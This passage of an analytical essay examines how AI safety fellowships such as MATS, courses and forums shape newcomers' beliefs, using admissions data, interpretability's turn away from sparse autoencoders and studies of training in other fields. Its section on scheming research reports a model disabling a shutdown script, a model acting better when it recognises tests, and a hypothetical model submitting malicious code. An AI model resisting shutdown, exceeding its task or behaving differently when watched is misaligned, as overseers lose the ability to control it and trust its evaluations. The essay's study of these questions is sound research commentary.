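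A commenter on the proposal described such a chain. In 2018, more than a dozen people told the commenter that AI would soon pass a certain threshold. When asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. Some of those smart people had heard it from others, who had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. The prediction turned out to be right about a year later, but the commenter had in effect heard it from only one person.

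The proposal works only if people know when they are deferring, and another commenter thought they often don't. Someone who hears "AI is ten years away, for these technical reasons" may believe the reasons persuaded them, when it was mostly the speaker's reputation. The reasons are usually filtered too, since the speaker may not mention the best counterarguments, or know them. A third commenter saw people in the community make the opposite mistake, which also avoids the argument. They dismissed critics such as Gary Marcus so automatically that the critics' skepticism made them more confident.

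### One community, with critics inside it

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024) that several overlapping movements have merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Four activities keep it going: building a community through forums and career advice, forecasting AI progress, publishing safety research, and running prize competitions. Each supports the others. Forums recruit people who then write the research, which the forums discuss and the prizes reward.

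Christiano's essay fits this account well. It began on a forum, was added to a course and became an option in a research questionnaire. In 2022, the organizers of a student contest for clear explanations of existing safety work also linked to it. Someone who encountered the essay in all of these places would rarely have had to leave the community.

Some researchers seem content with that. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, wrote on LessWrong in 2023 about why safety researchers outside universities don't publish in mainstream machine learning venues. According to Transformer, one reason they gave him was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Publishing there instead might not free anyone from shared blind spots, though. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the editors of the First Monday issue that carried Ahmed's study,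 who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what people can say in mainstream computer science.

Ahmed and her colleagues describe shared values and methods, but people who share these can still disagree a lot about conclusions. The homogenization account also requires forums to discourage people from attacking the standard arguments, and the evidence on that is mixed.

The forums do publish criticism. Krueger made his complaint on LessWrong, and KR had made an earlier one on the EA Forum. "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability", from 2023, challenged the reasons people gave for one of the field's most popular kinds of research, and by 2025 it had 329 points, a very high score. Among the many posts that link to Christiano's essay, only a fundraising appeal for LessWrong itself had more.

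Direct criticism of Christiano's essay scored lower. "Critiquing 'What failure looks like'" got 35 points, and a 2024 post arguing that the essay doesn't describe an existential risk at all got 13. Two posts that clarified or summarized the essay got 97 and 82. The critiques may just have been worse, but a newcomer browsing by score would find the explanations first. Scores also depend on the audience. "What if we just…didn't build AGI?", the AISES project mentioned earlier, was posted on the EA Forum and LessWrong on the same day in 2025 and got 64 points on the first and 8 on the second.

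Someone posted the opening of Ahmed's study of the community's habits to LessWrong. The post drew three comments, all about the abstract being hard to read or the page needing better formatting, and none about whether the study was right.

Some dissent reaches the teaching. One reason Christiano gave for fearing influence-seeking systems was that many goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a much narrower target. People now call this kind of reasoning a counting argument. The LessWrong post "Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong" includes a rebuttal of it, and Redwood Research pointed its 2026 fellows to that section. The list's compiler encouraged fellows to ask whether they agreed with the readings and how well the predictions had held up. Christiano's essay was recommended reading that week, and the rebuttal was optional.

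## Whom fellowships admit

MATS accepts only about 4–7% of its applicants, so selection alone could make its fellows like-minded. MATS later compared summer 2026 applicants' rankings of AI risks with mentors' choices, which provides some evidence on this.

The comparison is one of 31 analyses on a website dated 10 May 2026. The site lists no author, but MATS staff almost certainly wrote the analyses, which use private application records and mentors' evaluations to help redesign admissions for the autumn. One analysis cites a memo by Chris Ackerman, and the MATS staff page lists a research manager named Chris. Another attributes a labeling step to someone called Sanyu, and according to the same page, Sanyu "runs the MATS application process".

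One note, "Saved to project memory", suggests that an AI coding agent did part of the work. The written conclusions don't always match the tables, so it is safer to rely on the tables. For example, MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* treats government and policy references as a bad sign in its conclusions, but in its table, applicants with such a reference did better than those without one.

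### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows 2,203 applicants through admissions. They first described their background, experience and motivation, and chose research tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell short of a minimum standard, which left 1,991. A language model then graded their materials in more detail, and 804 went on to apply to particular streams. Streams looked more closely at 519 of them, for instance through an interview or a work test, and 189 made at least one stream's shortlist (MATS's term is "ranked"). MATS offered places to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

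The detailed grading removed 1,187 people, more than any other step. About three-quarters of applicants had chosen the empirical track, where the composite score was 50% research skills, 35% technical skills and 15% soft skills. The formula multiplies the research grade by 1 if an applicant's experience is directly relevant to the streams they want, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.6 if it is distant. Suppose two applicants get the same grade for every skill, but one has studied language models and the other epidemics. If MATS counts the second applicant's experience as distant, her composite is 20% lower. An economist or evolutionary biologist of the kind KR wanted to hear from would probably face the same reduction in this track.

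The composite mattered a lot. According to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?*, which covers the summer 2026 round (MATS 10.0), a randomly chosen shortlisted applicant in the empirical track had a higher composite than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 82% of the time. This is partly because the composite largely decided which applicants the mentors saw. Among those who reached the mentors, the figure falls to 68%.

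This was also the first round with a central review. Streams used to review their own applicants, so if one stream undervalued an unusual background, another might still see its merits. When everyone is screened with the same rubrics, an applicant they undervalue can lose her chance with every stream at once.

Mentors still made their own choices among the people who got through. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* compared the composite with how 25 streams ranked their favorites. The correlation ranged from −0.60 to 0.88 and was negative for seven streams. Most of the lists were short, some with only five names, so part of this variation is noise, but the mentors seem unlikely to have all wanted the same kind of person.

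### The risk-ranking score

MATS wanted to know whether applicants were working on AI safety "for the right reasons". It gave each applicant's ranking of AI risks a score from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched a reference ordering, and then divided the applicants into fifths by score:

| Fifth of applicants | Mean score | A stream took a closer look | Shortlisted | Shortlisted, of those who got a closer look |
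|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 40.5 | 15.8% | 3.8% | 24% |
| Second | 57.9 | 18.5% | 5.3% | 29% |
| Middle | 69.7 | 26.1% | 8.4% | 32% |
| Fourth | 81.2 | 26.9% | 10.5% | 39% |
| Highest | 94.8 | 30.7% | 15.1% | 49% |

(The last column divides the shortlisted share by the share that got a closer look.)

People in the highest fifth were four times as likely to make a shortlist as people in the lowest, but the shortlisted group still held quite varied opinions. Multiplying the size of each fifth by its success rate gives about 17, 23, 37, 47 and 64 shortlisted people, from lowest to highest. Their mean score was about 77, compared with 69 for all applicants. The standard deviation of their scores, roughly the typical distance from the average, was only slightly lower, at about 17 compared with about 19 for all applicants.

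These estimates use each fifth's mean score for everyone in it, so the true spread was somewhat wider in both groups. But selection clearly moved the average more than it narrowed the range. Two people picked at random from the shortlist had a 24% chance of coming from the same fifth, compared with 20% for two random applicants. If MATS had chosen by this score alone, the whole shortlist would have come from the highest fifth.

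We can't tell how much agreement a score of 69 or 77 represents, because MATS shows neither the reference ordering nor the scoring formula. Suppose there were five risks, which make ten pairs, and the score was the percentage of pairs an applicant ordered the same way as the reference. The average applicant would then match about seven pairs, and the average shortlisted applicant between seven and eight. Someone who ordered the risks at random would match five on average. If the real formula works anything like this, applicants leaned toward MATS's ordering before MATS rejected anyone. The courses and forums may have taught them that ordering, or people who disagreed with it may not have applied.

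MATS's figures suggest that roughly half of the gap in shortlisting between high and low scorers arose after a stream had shown interest in an applicant, although MATS concludes that most of the score's association with success arose before mentors reviewed anyone. Applicants in the highest fifth of scores were about twice as likely as those in the lowest to get a closer look from a stream. Among those who got one, the highest fifth were again about twice as likely to be shortlisted, which makes the overall gap fourfold. A shortlisted applicant outscored an unsuccessful one about 65% of the time in the whole pool and 61% of the time among the empirical applicants who reached the mentors.

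This doesn't show that mentors chose people for their opinions about risk. Applicants who had thought harder about AI safety may have both scored higher on the risk ranking and written better research proposals. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* tested whether the risk-ranking score helps predict who makes a shortlist once the composite is known. Adding the score raised the composite's 68% figure by about three percentage points, but the margin of error included zero.

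### Agreement or understanding

A high score could mean that an applicant agrees with MATS about which risks matter most, that they know the field well enough to understand why researchers worry about some risks more than others, or both. MATS (2026) told applicants that it ideally wanted people whose knowledge of the field matched that of a graduate of BlueDot's technical or governance course. With more than two thousand people applying, it would be reasonable to want a quick test of that knowledge.

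Suppose the reference ordering puts takeover by misaligned AI first and mass unemployment last. One applicant puts unemployment first because it is the only risk she has read about. Another knows the arguments about takeover well but thinks developers will catch misaligned systems early, so also puts unemployment first. If their rankings are otherwise the same, they get the same low score, and if MATS rejects both, it loses a critic as well as a beginner. A third applicant privately agrees with the critic but guesses what MATS wants and scores 100.

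The score therefore tests more than understanding. Well-informed people disagree about which risks deserve priority, as BlueDot's interviews with experts showed, and any who disagreed with the reference would lose points for saying so. An applicant can pass without agreeing, as the third one does. But when MATS scores the order without the reasons, knowledge helps an applicant only if it leads her to MATS's answer or lets her predict it.

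In four earlier rounds, mentors rated admitted fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and "mission alignment". MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that one overall factor accounted for 60–69% of the variation in these ratings. MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a good impression on one quality raises the ratings for the others. Ratings like these might therefore not show that a fellow knew the field thoroughly but rejected its priorities.

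MATS could separate the two readings by asking applicants for their own ranking and then for the one they think most safety researchers would give. The accuracy of the second ranking would measure knowledge of the field's opinions, and the gap between the two would measure disagreement. The fellowship would be selecting for understanding if mentors shortlisted people with accurate second rankings regardless of the gap, and for agreement if a large gap hurt the chances of applicants who were equally well informed.

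One applicant's experience suggests that some mentors value originality. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is by someone who joined an OpenAI safety stream in autumn 2026 with no AI safety experience on their résumé. They had the impression that an essay had won them the interview, and they advise others to pick topics that few applicants will choose and to avoid follow-ups that a paper already suggests. This is evidence of freedom within a research area, but a mentor who rewards an original way to catch deceptive systems could still be put off by an argument that deception isn't worth studying.

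### Courses, references and second attempts

In the summer 2026 data, applicants who had ticked more kinds of AI safety activity on the form, such as courses and research programs, were barely more likely to be shortlisted. A shortlisted applicant had ticked more kinds than one who was not shortlisted only about 52% of the time, counting ties as half, when chance would give 50%. The difference should be larger if fellowships mainly wanted people who had followed the usual route.

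Courses may still make a difference, since someone who had attended three research programs might tick the same single box as someone who had attended one. A mistake in the form also spoiled a more useful comparison, between BlueDot's graduates and similar people who had never taken a course. Applicants who ticked "research program" got follow-up questions about courses, and those who ticked "structured course" got questions about research programs. How long people had been involved in AI safety did predict success a little, at about 60%, although only 1,235 people gave a usable answer.

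References from AI safety organizations were a much clearer advantage. Streams shortlisted 19.6% of the 250 applicants who had one, compared with about 9% of applicants who had only other references on record. The second figure drops to 7.2% if it includes the 412 applicants with no reference on record, but many of them had dropped out before MATS collected any. About three-quarters of all shortlisted applicants had no reference from a safety organization.

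Mentors would be right to pay attention to a reference from someone at a safety organization if that person has watched the applicant do good research. But a student who had argued with everyone there might not have asked for a reference, or might have received a lukewarm one.

MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* offers a small check on this from the previous round. Fellows with a safety referee later received an average mentor rating of 7.65, compared with 7.31 for other fellows. Knowing whether a fellow had a safety referee did not improve predictions based on central reviewers' scores, among the 59 fellows for whom MATS could make the comparison. One of those scores was for "AI safety motivation", so the check can't show whether the reference reflected skill or outlook.

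People who had applied before were also more likely to be shortlisted. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams shortlisted 15.2% of them and 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants were about a quarter of the pool but nearly half of the shortlist. MATS suggests that they may have developed their thinking about AI safety or learned to write a better application. People who came to find the field's arguments less convincing after a rejection presumably didn't reapply, so the shortlist would not include them.

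### What a stricter filter would do

MATS recommends keeping the risk-ranking question as an effective screen that takes little effort, and Ackerman argues in a memo for filtering harder on commitment to AI safety. Such screening is tempting because a computer can score a ranking quickly, and MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that completed applications rose from 878 to 2,210 in three rounds.

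The question barely narrowed the range of scores as one piece of information among many, but using it as a strict cutoff would have removed most of that range. If only the top two fifths had been eligible in summer 2026, 77 of the 188 shortlisted people with a score would have been excluded. The mean score of the rest would have been about 89, and the standard deviation, estimated in the same way as before, would have fallen from 17 to about 7.

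Nobody knows whether those 77 people would have done worse research. Mentors had not yet evaluated the summer fellows when MATS did its analysis. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that in the three previous rounds, everything MATS could measure at the application stage explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings. An admissions process that predicts so little will make many mistakes, but some of those mistakes let in people whom a more consistent process would have turned away.

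MATS may be moving away from asking applicants to rank risks. Its description of the winter 2027 application doesn't mention a ranking. It lists two answers of 200–600 words, a 20-minute reasoning test and, for some tracks, extra questions. Written answers could let a critic explain an unusual priority, provided that the people or models grading them reward the explanation and not just the conclusion.

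Anthropic says people may be a good fit for its fellows program if they are motivated by reducing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. At launch, it also said it valued "unique perspectives and experiences" and was just as interested in people new to the field who had exceptional technical ability and a genuine interest in safe AI. These criteria leave plenty of room for people who disagree about which catastrophe is likely and how to prevent it, but less for people who doubt that catastrophe is a serious possibility.

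For its Washington program, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) promises a commitment to "intellectual diversity and bipartisanship" and a mix of political backgrounds, but its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* doesn't give admissions figures that would show how well this works. Political variety should produce more disagreement about remedies, such as whether governments should license AI companies, than about threat models, since a conservative and a progressive may have learned about the dangers from the same course. GovAI's London program has a narrower appeal. *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* encourages applications from people who want to use their careers to help decision-makers navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI, and someone who expects no such transition is unlikely to apply.

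## How mentors shape what new researchers work on and believe

A new MATS fellow has about ten weeks to produce research, often in an unfamiliar area, and the quickest way to start is to take on a project a mentor already wants done. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, mentors in the Anthropic stream pitch projects at the start, and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows try projects for about a week and then state their preferences. From the second week, whoever pitched a project is its primary mentor and main decision-maker. Fellows in this stream frequently get funding and mentoring to finish the work afterward, usually as first or joint first author of a paper. They often go on to safety jobs at places like Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. A mentor's question may therefore become the fellow's first publication in the field and the main thing an employer knows about them.

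Fellows get more choice in some streams than in others. In one stream on scheming (an AI system covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend), the mentors set the project's direction. One biosecurity mentor gives fellows "wide latitude", subject to the mentor's agreement. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues) reports that mentors most commonly "shaped" a fellow's project, while some assigned a topic or offered a list.

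Mentors have reasons to steer fellows toward their own work. In that round, 95% of mentors said that time spent on one more fellow would have been taken from their own projects, and advancing those projects was among the benefits of mentoring they named most often. This steering may also be good for fellows, because an experienced researcher's research question will often be better than a beginner's.

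Mentors still matter when the program ends, because MATS considers their endorsements when deciding who gets an extension. Alumni also value what a mentor can do for their careers. MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the program had helped them, and 123 replied. They mentioned research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times, a mentor's reference 21 times and one-to-one support from staff 13 times. Skill was the most common single answer, but résumés, connections and references together got 75 of the 126 mentions, and MATS concluded that alumni named skill less often than networks and credentials.

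These are the opinions of people who chose to answer, and successful alumni were probably more likely to answer. Still, the 21 mentions of references suggest one way mentors could affect what fellows say. A fellow who hopes for a good reference has some reason to keep quiet about doubts, even if the mentor would have welcomed them.

### "Download but don't defer"

MATS has known about this worry for years. *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns* (Kidd, 2023) responds to critics who thought that programs were growing the field too fast and filling it with naive or overly deferent people. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, replied that fellows spend far more time with each other than with their mentors, and that several had switched mentors when their interests diverged. Staff mixed fellows from different mentors' streams in housing and discussion groups. They also told fellows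 to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how a mentor thinks without simply adopting the mentor's conclusions. On the vocabulary account, new researchers learn this way throughout their route into the field.

Arguing with peers helps most when they start with different assumptions. Kidd wrote that fellows generally came from the AI safety and effective altruism communities, and MATS required them to know the material in AGI Safety Fundamentals. People from different streams could challenge a fellow's choice of solution, but fewer would have arrived with doubts about the problem it was meant to solve.

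MATS required fellows to write a research plan that included a threat model, which should make it clear when a fellow has never thought about the purpose of the work. In summer 2023, the alumni who reviewed the plans found that fellows were much better at describing concrete steps than at explaining why the research would help. One would expect this if mentors had supplied the purpose, though beginners who chose their own projects might have the same trouble.

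In response, MATS started weekly strategy discussions the following winter. The *MATS AI Safety Strategy Curriculum* allowed for disagreement. One required text argued that regulating AI could raise the risk of extinction, and one exercise was to list the premises of Karnofsky's argument that AI could defeat humanity and consider whether he had made a mistake. On interpretability, however, the main reading list included Evan Hubinger's outline of how the research might progress, while "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability" was optional. About half of that cohort's final presentations featured interpretability.

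The median fellow attended four of the seven discussions, and 57% would have preferred fewer. MATS planned to make later discussions opt-in, which would save time, but the fellows who most needed them might skip them. For summer 2024, MATS cut the number of weeks and chose a few core readings because many fellows hadn't had time for the full list. One discussion question that summer was why Alex Turner, a MATS mentor the previous winter, now criticized his own earlier post on why AI systems might seek power. Working through that question would show fellows that a mentor can be wrong about his own argument.

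### Who chooses the mentors

The choice of mentors probably affects fellows' research more than any discussion group does. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor a total of 223 fellows, but MATS had room for only 80 fellows. Twelve advisors from safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy groups and funders rated the mentor applicants. MATS generally accepted anyone who averaged at least 7 out of 10. It also accepted some who averaged between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly because it suspected its advisors had lingering biases.

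That second group matters because averaging favors applicants nobody objects to. An applicant who gets a 7 from all four advisors gets in. Someone with an unusual agenda might get two 10s, a 4 and a 3, which average 6.75, and would depend on MATS's discretion to get in.

MATS calls its system a "chain of trust". It selects advisors, who select mentors, who select fellows, who often select the projects. This chain can pass a bias along, but it can also weaken it. Suppose half the candidates at each stage hold some view, 80% of the advisors hold it, and everyone picks someone from their own side 60% of the time. Then 56% of mentors and 51% of fellows would hold the view. If people pick their own side 90% of the time, the figures are 74% and 69%. Real candidates are probably not evenly divided, since MATS looked for advisors with experience in the "AI existential safety community" and many fellows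 come from the same community. One commenter thought outsiders could judge the process better if MATS published the advisors' names.

### The rush into interpretability

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to reverse-engineer neural networks, much as a programmer might work out how a program operates without its source code. For several years it was among the most popular subjects for newcomers. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe MATS as a key entry point for people from outside machine learning.

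Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, accounts for a good part of this influence. In late 2023 he accepted 30 people for a month of online training, and 10 of them became MATS fellows in a cohort of 63. The trainees read the same papers in groups, though they also debated whether the field was useful. Nanda has kept this format. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), posted to the discrete mathematics mailing list DMANET, advertised a five-week trial for about 32 candidates, so at least some of the recruiting now reaches people who may never have visited LessWrong.

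The assigned papers included Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity", which had just popularized a technique called the sparse autoencoder. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry would correspond to one recognizable concept, such as a city or a lie.

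Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from an older tradition of studying language models, thought the newcomers were missing a lot of earlier work. Popular guides often began their literature reviews in 2021 or 2022, although researchers had published such analyses since 2016. Some of the older group complained that the newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe also noted that academics had begun to call their own work "mechanistic" to attract students and grants. If so, more people used the label than had independently decided that the approach was promising.

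Criticism also came from within AI safety. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued that one method after another had caused excitement and then disappointed. They thought mechanistic interpretability should get attention based on its track record, not mainly on the feelings of Anthropic's leaders and associated funders. Hendrycks was promoting a rival approach, but by then good evidence supported part of the complaint.

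In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the model's internal signals. The team decided to give lower priority to fundamental work on sparse autoencoders.

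Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, finding that simpler methods did about as well in several settings where the technique first looked promising. Nanda was a coauthor, and MATS lists the paper among its fellows' research. The researchers admitted in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but each time they found a strong baseline (a simpler method for comparison), the apparent improvement disappeared.

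This is hard to explain if fellows only repeat what their mentors hope is true. About a year and a half after the paper that made the technique popular, a mentor who had taught many people to use it helped publish evidence against it. But researchers in the older tradition could have warned them sooner. They had learned from their work on probes that results without proper baselines can be misleading, as when a probe seemed to extract more information from random numbers than from a trained model. A newcomer whose reading began in 2021 could easily have missed that lesson.

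At the end of 2025, Nanda's team went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, giving up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks and deciding to judge its methods by whether they solved measurable safety problems. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and it wrote that better tests would have taught it more, faster. It still considered the autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for. Nanda (2025) presented the new approach soon afterward in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

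The negative results are evidence that people inside the field could test its favorite method honestly. But the size of the earlier rush, and the months spent improving metrics whose meaning was unclear, are evidence that too many people had followed the same lead. MATS had noticed the imbalance before the results came in, and in 2024 it planned to reduce interpretability's share. For the following winter, it accepted relatively few interpretability researchers as mentors, though those it chose received a somewhat larger share of the fellows.

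The team also urged other interpretability researchers to begin their next project by choosing a measurable task, which could start another rush. One critic responded in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that under these rules, only work that beats a benchmark survives, whether or not it produces understanding. MATS still offered the more ambitious kind of research in autumn 2026, through a stream at the Alignment Research Center on explaining mechanistically how networks behave. The Anthropic stream included model internals alongside control, oversight, security and several other subjects. A count of MATS projects by topic from 2024 to 2026 would show whether fellows had spread across topics or moved together to a new one.

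### How many people should work on the favorite

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a field can put too many people on its best idea, even if everyone correctly agrees which idea is best. Each extra worker usually helps less as an approach gets more crowded, so some of them would do more good working on a less promising one.

Suppose a field has 20 researchers and two approaches. If n people work on the first, its chance of success is 0.6 × n/(n + 5). With the same number of people, the second is half as likely to succeed, at 0.3 × n/(n + 5). If all 20 choose the first, they have a 48% chance of success. If 14 choose the first and 6 the second, the chance that at least one works is 53%, assuming that the two succeed or fail independently. But a researcher who joins the approach most likely to work will always choose the first.

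Kitcher showed that ambition can help spread researchers across approaches. Suppose researchers want personal credit and everyone working on an approach has an equal chance of receiving it. They will settle with 15 people on the first approach and 5 on the second, because at that point everyone on either approach has a 3% chance of getting the credit. The community's chance of success is still about 53%. The less popular approach attracts people because they have fewer competitors there.

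This depends on the field giving credit for unpopular work. If success with the second approach earned only half as much credit, 19 people would choose the first, and the chance that anyone succeeds would fall to about 50%. Fellowships can cause this problem if the people who write references and make job offers all prefer the same approach, but they can also correct it. Rocket and colleagues say that MATS aims for a "diverse portfolio of research bets" and considers how each mentor would complement the others. MATS has roughly 60 fellows in a field of about 500 technical researchers, so its choices could noticeably change how many people work on each approach.

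In papers from 2007 and 2010, Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, studied how communication affects such choices. In his model, each scientist tries whichever of two methods they currently think is better, then sees their own results and those of the people they are connected to. If everyone hears about the same run of bad luck with the better method, they may all abandon it, and then nobody collects the evidence that would bring them back. Less connected groups take longer to agree but are more likely to agree on the right answer, because some people keep working on a method that others have dropped.

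Suppose, to simplify, that a new method really is better, but a single test has a 30% chance of making it look worse. If one group runs the first test and everyone else gives up when it fails, the field loses the method 30% of the time. If five groups each test it before hearing from the others, all five will drop it only about 0.2% of the time.

Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reexamined Zollman's model in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard to learn about, for instance when there are few researchers, each collects little data, and the two methods are almost equally good. When evidence is plentiful or one method is much better, a well-connected group is about as reliable as a less connected one and reaches an answer faster.

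Interpretability may have been in both situations. When researchers judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity, they learned little from each new result about whether the tool was useful, so having more groups work separately would have helped. Comparisons with simple baselines were much more informative, and there was a good case for sharing them quickly. The ambitious goal of fully understanding a network is still hard to test. Nanda's team advises most researchers to check after about two weeks whether a line of work shows promise, but acknowledges that the more ambitious approach might succeed with more time. If every mentor gave the same advice, the field could drop that approach because of a few slow months.

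### Apes and scheming machines

The interpretability researchers could test their tools against alternatives, but it is harder to check whether mentors have given fellows an exaggerated idea of the danger from AI. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, raises this problem and compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language.

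A chimpanzee named Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. She might have been naming the water and then the bird, though admirers took the signs as a new compound word. Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of Nim's signs imitated his trainers'. Summerfield and colleagues saw similar weaknesses in work on AI scheming, including reliance on striking anecdotes, missing control conditions, and descriptions that attributed human motives to software.

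They also thought the researchers' social world made these mistakes more likely. In a passage that Transformer quotes, they observed that most of the papers came from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a tight-knit community that expected very powerful AI soon. They warned of an "ever-present risk of researcher bias and 'groupthink'". The overlap is the kind of independent reason for doubt that Vavova asks for, since one can notice it without first deciding whether AI systems scheme. It justifies checking the experiments more carefully, but it can't show that any particular result is wrong. The journalist Sigal Samuel pointed out in Vox that the critics wanted more rigor because they took the risk seriously.

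One of the Google DeepMind team's own studies shows why the warning was useful. Researchers gave an AI model math problems and told it that it would be shut down before it finished them. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even after they asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but when the researchers read the model's written reasoning, they found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. Once they told it that shutdown took priority over the math, it always allowed the shutdown.

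But tests can also make a system look safer than it is. Anthropic's usual tests found no misaligned behavior in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When interpretability researchers weakened the model's internal signal associated with being tested, it showed misaligned behavior about 8% of the time. A community too eager to find scheming would welcome the 8% result, but the original result of zero was clearly less reliable.

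Researchers who study scheming have since taken some of the critics' advice. The MATS stream on the subject aims to build a "science of scheming", with controlled experiments and measurements of how often models try to please their overseers at the expense of what developers want. Its fellows still start from their mentors' view that the subject deserves study, but the experiments could produce results their mentors didn't expect.

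Suppose a model undergoing a security test submits malicious code to a real software project. The incident could become another Washoe story if researchers reported it on its own. They could instead replay the scenario many times, changing one detail at a time. In some replays, they might tell the model that the project belongs to a real person who has nothing to do with the test. If the attacks stopped, the model had probably mistaken the project for part of the test, but that explanation would be much less likely if they continued.

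Even then, the attacks would be weak evidence for the threat model in which a system hides long-term goals of its own, since the model might have attacked only to complete its assignment. The researchers could check this by adding an equally easy, honest way to finish the task. If the model always took the honest way, there would be much less reason to suspect it of scheming.

If a newer model attacked less often in the same replays, it might be better behaved, or it might only be better at spotting tests. One way to find out would be to weaken the signal of being tested, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5.

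## What controlled studies of training in other fields show

BlueDot's outcome study followed only people who took the course, so it can't separate the course's effect from other causes. A graduate who thinks catastrophe is more likely than she did in January may have been influenced by the course or the news, or she may already have been moving toward that view when she applied. The claim that studying economics makes students selfish has the same problem. Conversable Economist's *Maybe Studying Economics Does Not Make You Selfish* (2024) points out that selfish people may be more likely to choose economics.

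A comparison group helps separate a course's effect from outside influences. Suppose participants' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises from 12% to 20% during a course, while the average among applicants on the waiting list rises from 10% to 15% over the same weeks. The news and other outside influences probably explain about five points of the participants' rise, which leaves three for the course. Economists call this difference-in-differences. It allows for participants having started out more worried, but it fails if their worry would have grown faster anyway, for instance because the organizers picked the keenest applicants. Assigning places by lottery would deal with both problems. Researchers in other fields have come closer to doing this than anyone has in AI safety.

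### Two weeks of economics for judges

From 1976 to 1998, a center founded by the legal scholar Henry Manne taught economics to US federal judges. The course was usually two weeks at a beachside hotel, with expenses covered. Corporations and pro-business foundations provided much of the money. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) compares each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. The center admitted judges first come, first served, and for about a decade had more applicants than places, so the year a judge got in was partly luck. Courts also assign most cases at random, so a different mix of cases is unlikely to explain any change in the trained judges' decisions.

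After the course, appeals judges voted against labor and environmental agencies about 16 percentage points more often, based on about 2,600 votes. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, based on about 71,000 sentences. For a few years, appeals judges also used more economic language in their opinions but no more statistical language, so they seem to have learned how to frame cases more than how to check facts.

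One district judge, Robert Carter, considered himself a social progressive and thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy". But he said the course had led him to weigh the cost of a social good against the gain, which he had never thought through before. This is very close to KR's worry about framing, because Carter rejected many of his teachers' conclusions but still adopted their way of setting up the question.

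The judges may have been right to change. An earlier study by Baye and Wright, which Ash and colleagues cite, found that parties were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with economics training.

The program invited liberal economists as well as conservative ones, but George Priest, who taught there regularly, recalled that the liberals were given topics where their politics hardly mattered: "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous." Someone checking an AI safety syllabus for balance should therefore look at whether it includes critics and which topics they discuss.

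The result on agencies has an important weakness. In several versions of the analysis, judges' votes had already begun to change in the three years before they attended, so some may have signed up because their views were shifting. Other versions don't show this earlier trend, but Ash and colleagues can't rule out that explanation. They also can't estimate how judges who never attended would have responded, or how long the effects lasted. The center kept mailing judges material and inviting them to more events, so the two weeks may not account for all of the effects.

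Still, this is the best evidence that a short course can change how professionals make important decisions. The judges were experienced, and their lifetime appointments meant they didn't need a reference from Manne. Newcomers to AI safety have less experience to weigh against what they hear, which could make them easier to persuade. But BlueDot's 25-hour course is much less intensive, and many of its participants are already worried about AI when they arrive. A fellowship is more like the Manne program because it is full-time and leaves people with lasting contacts.

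### Ten pages on eating meat

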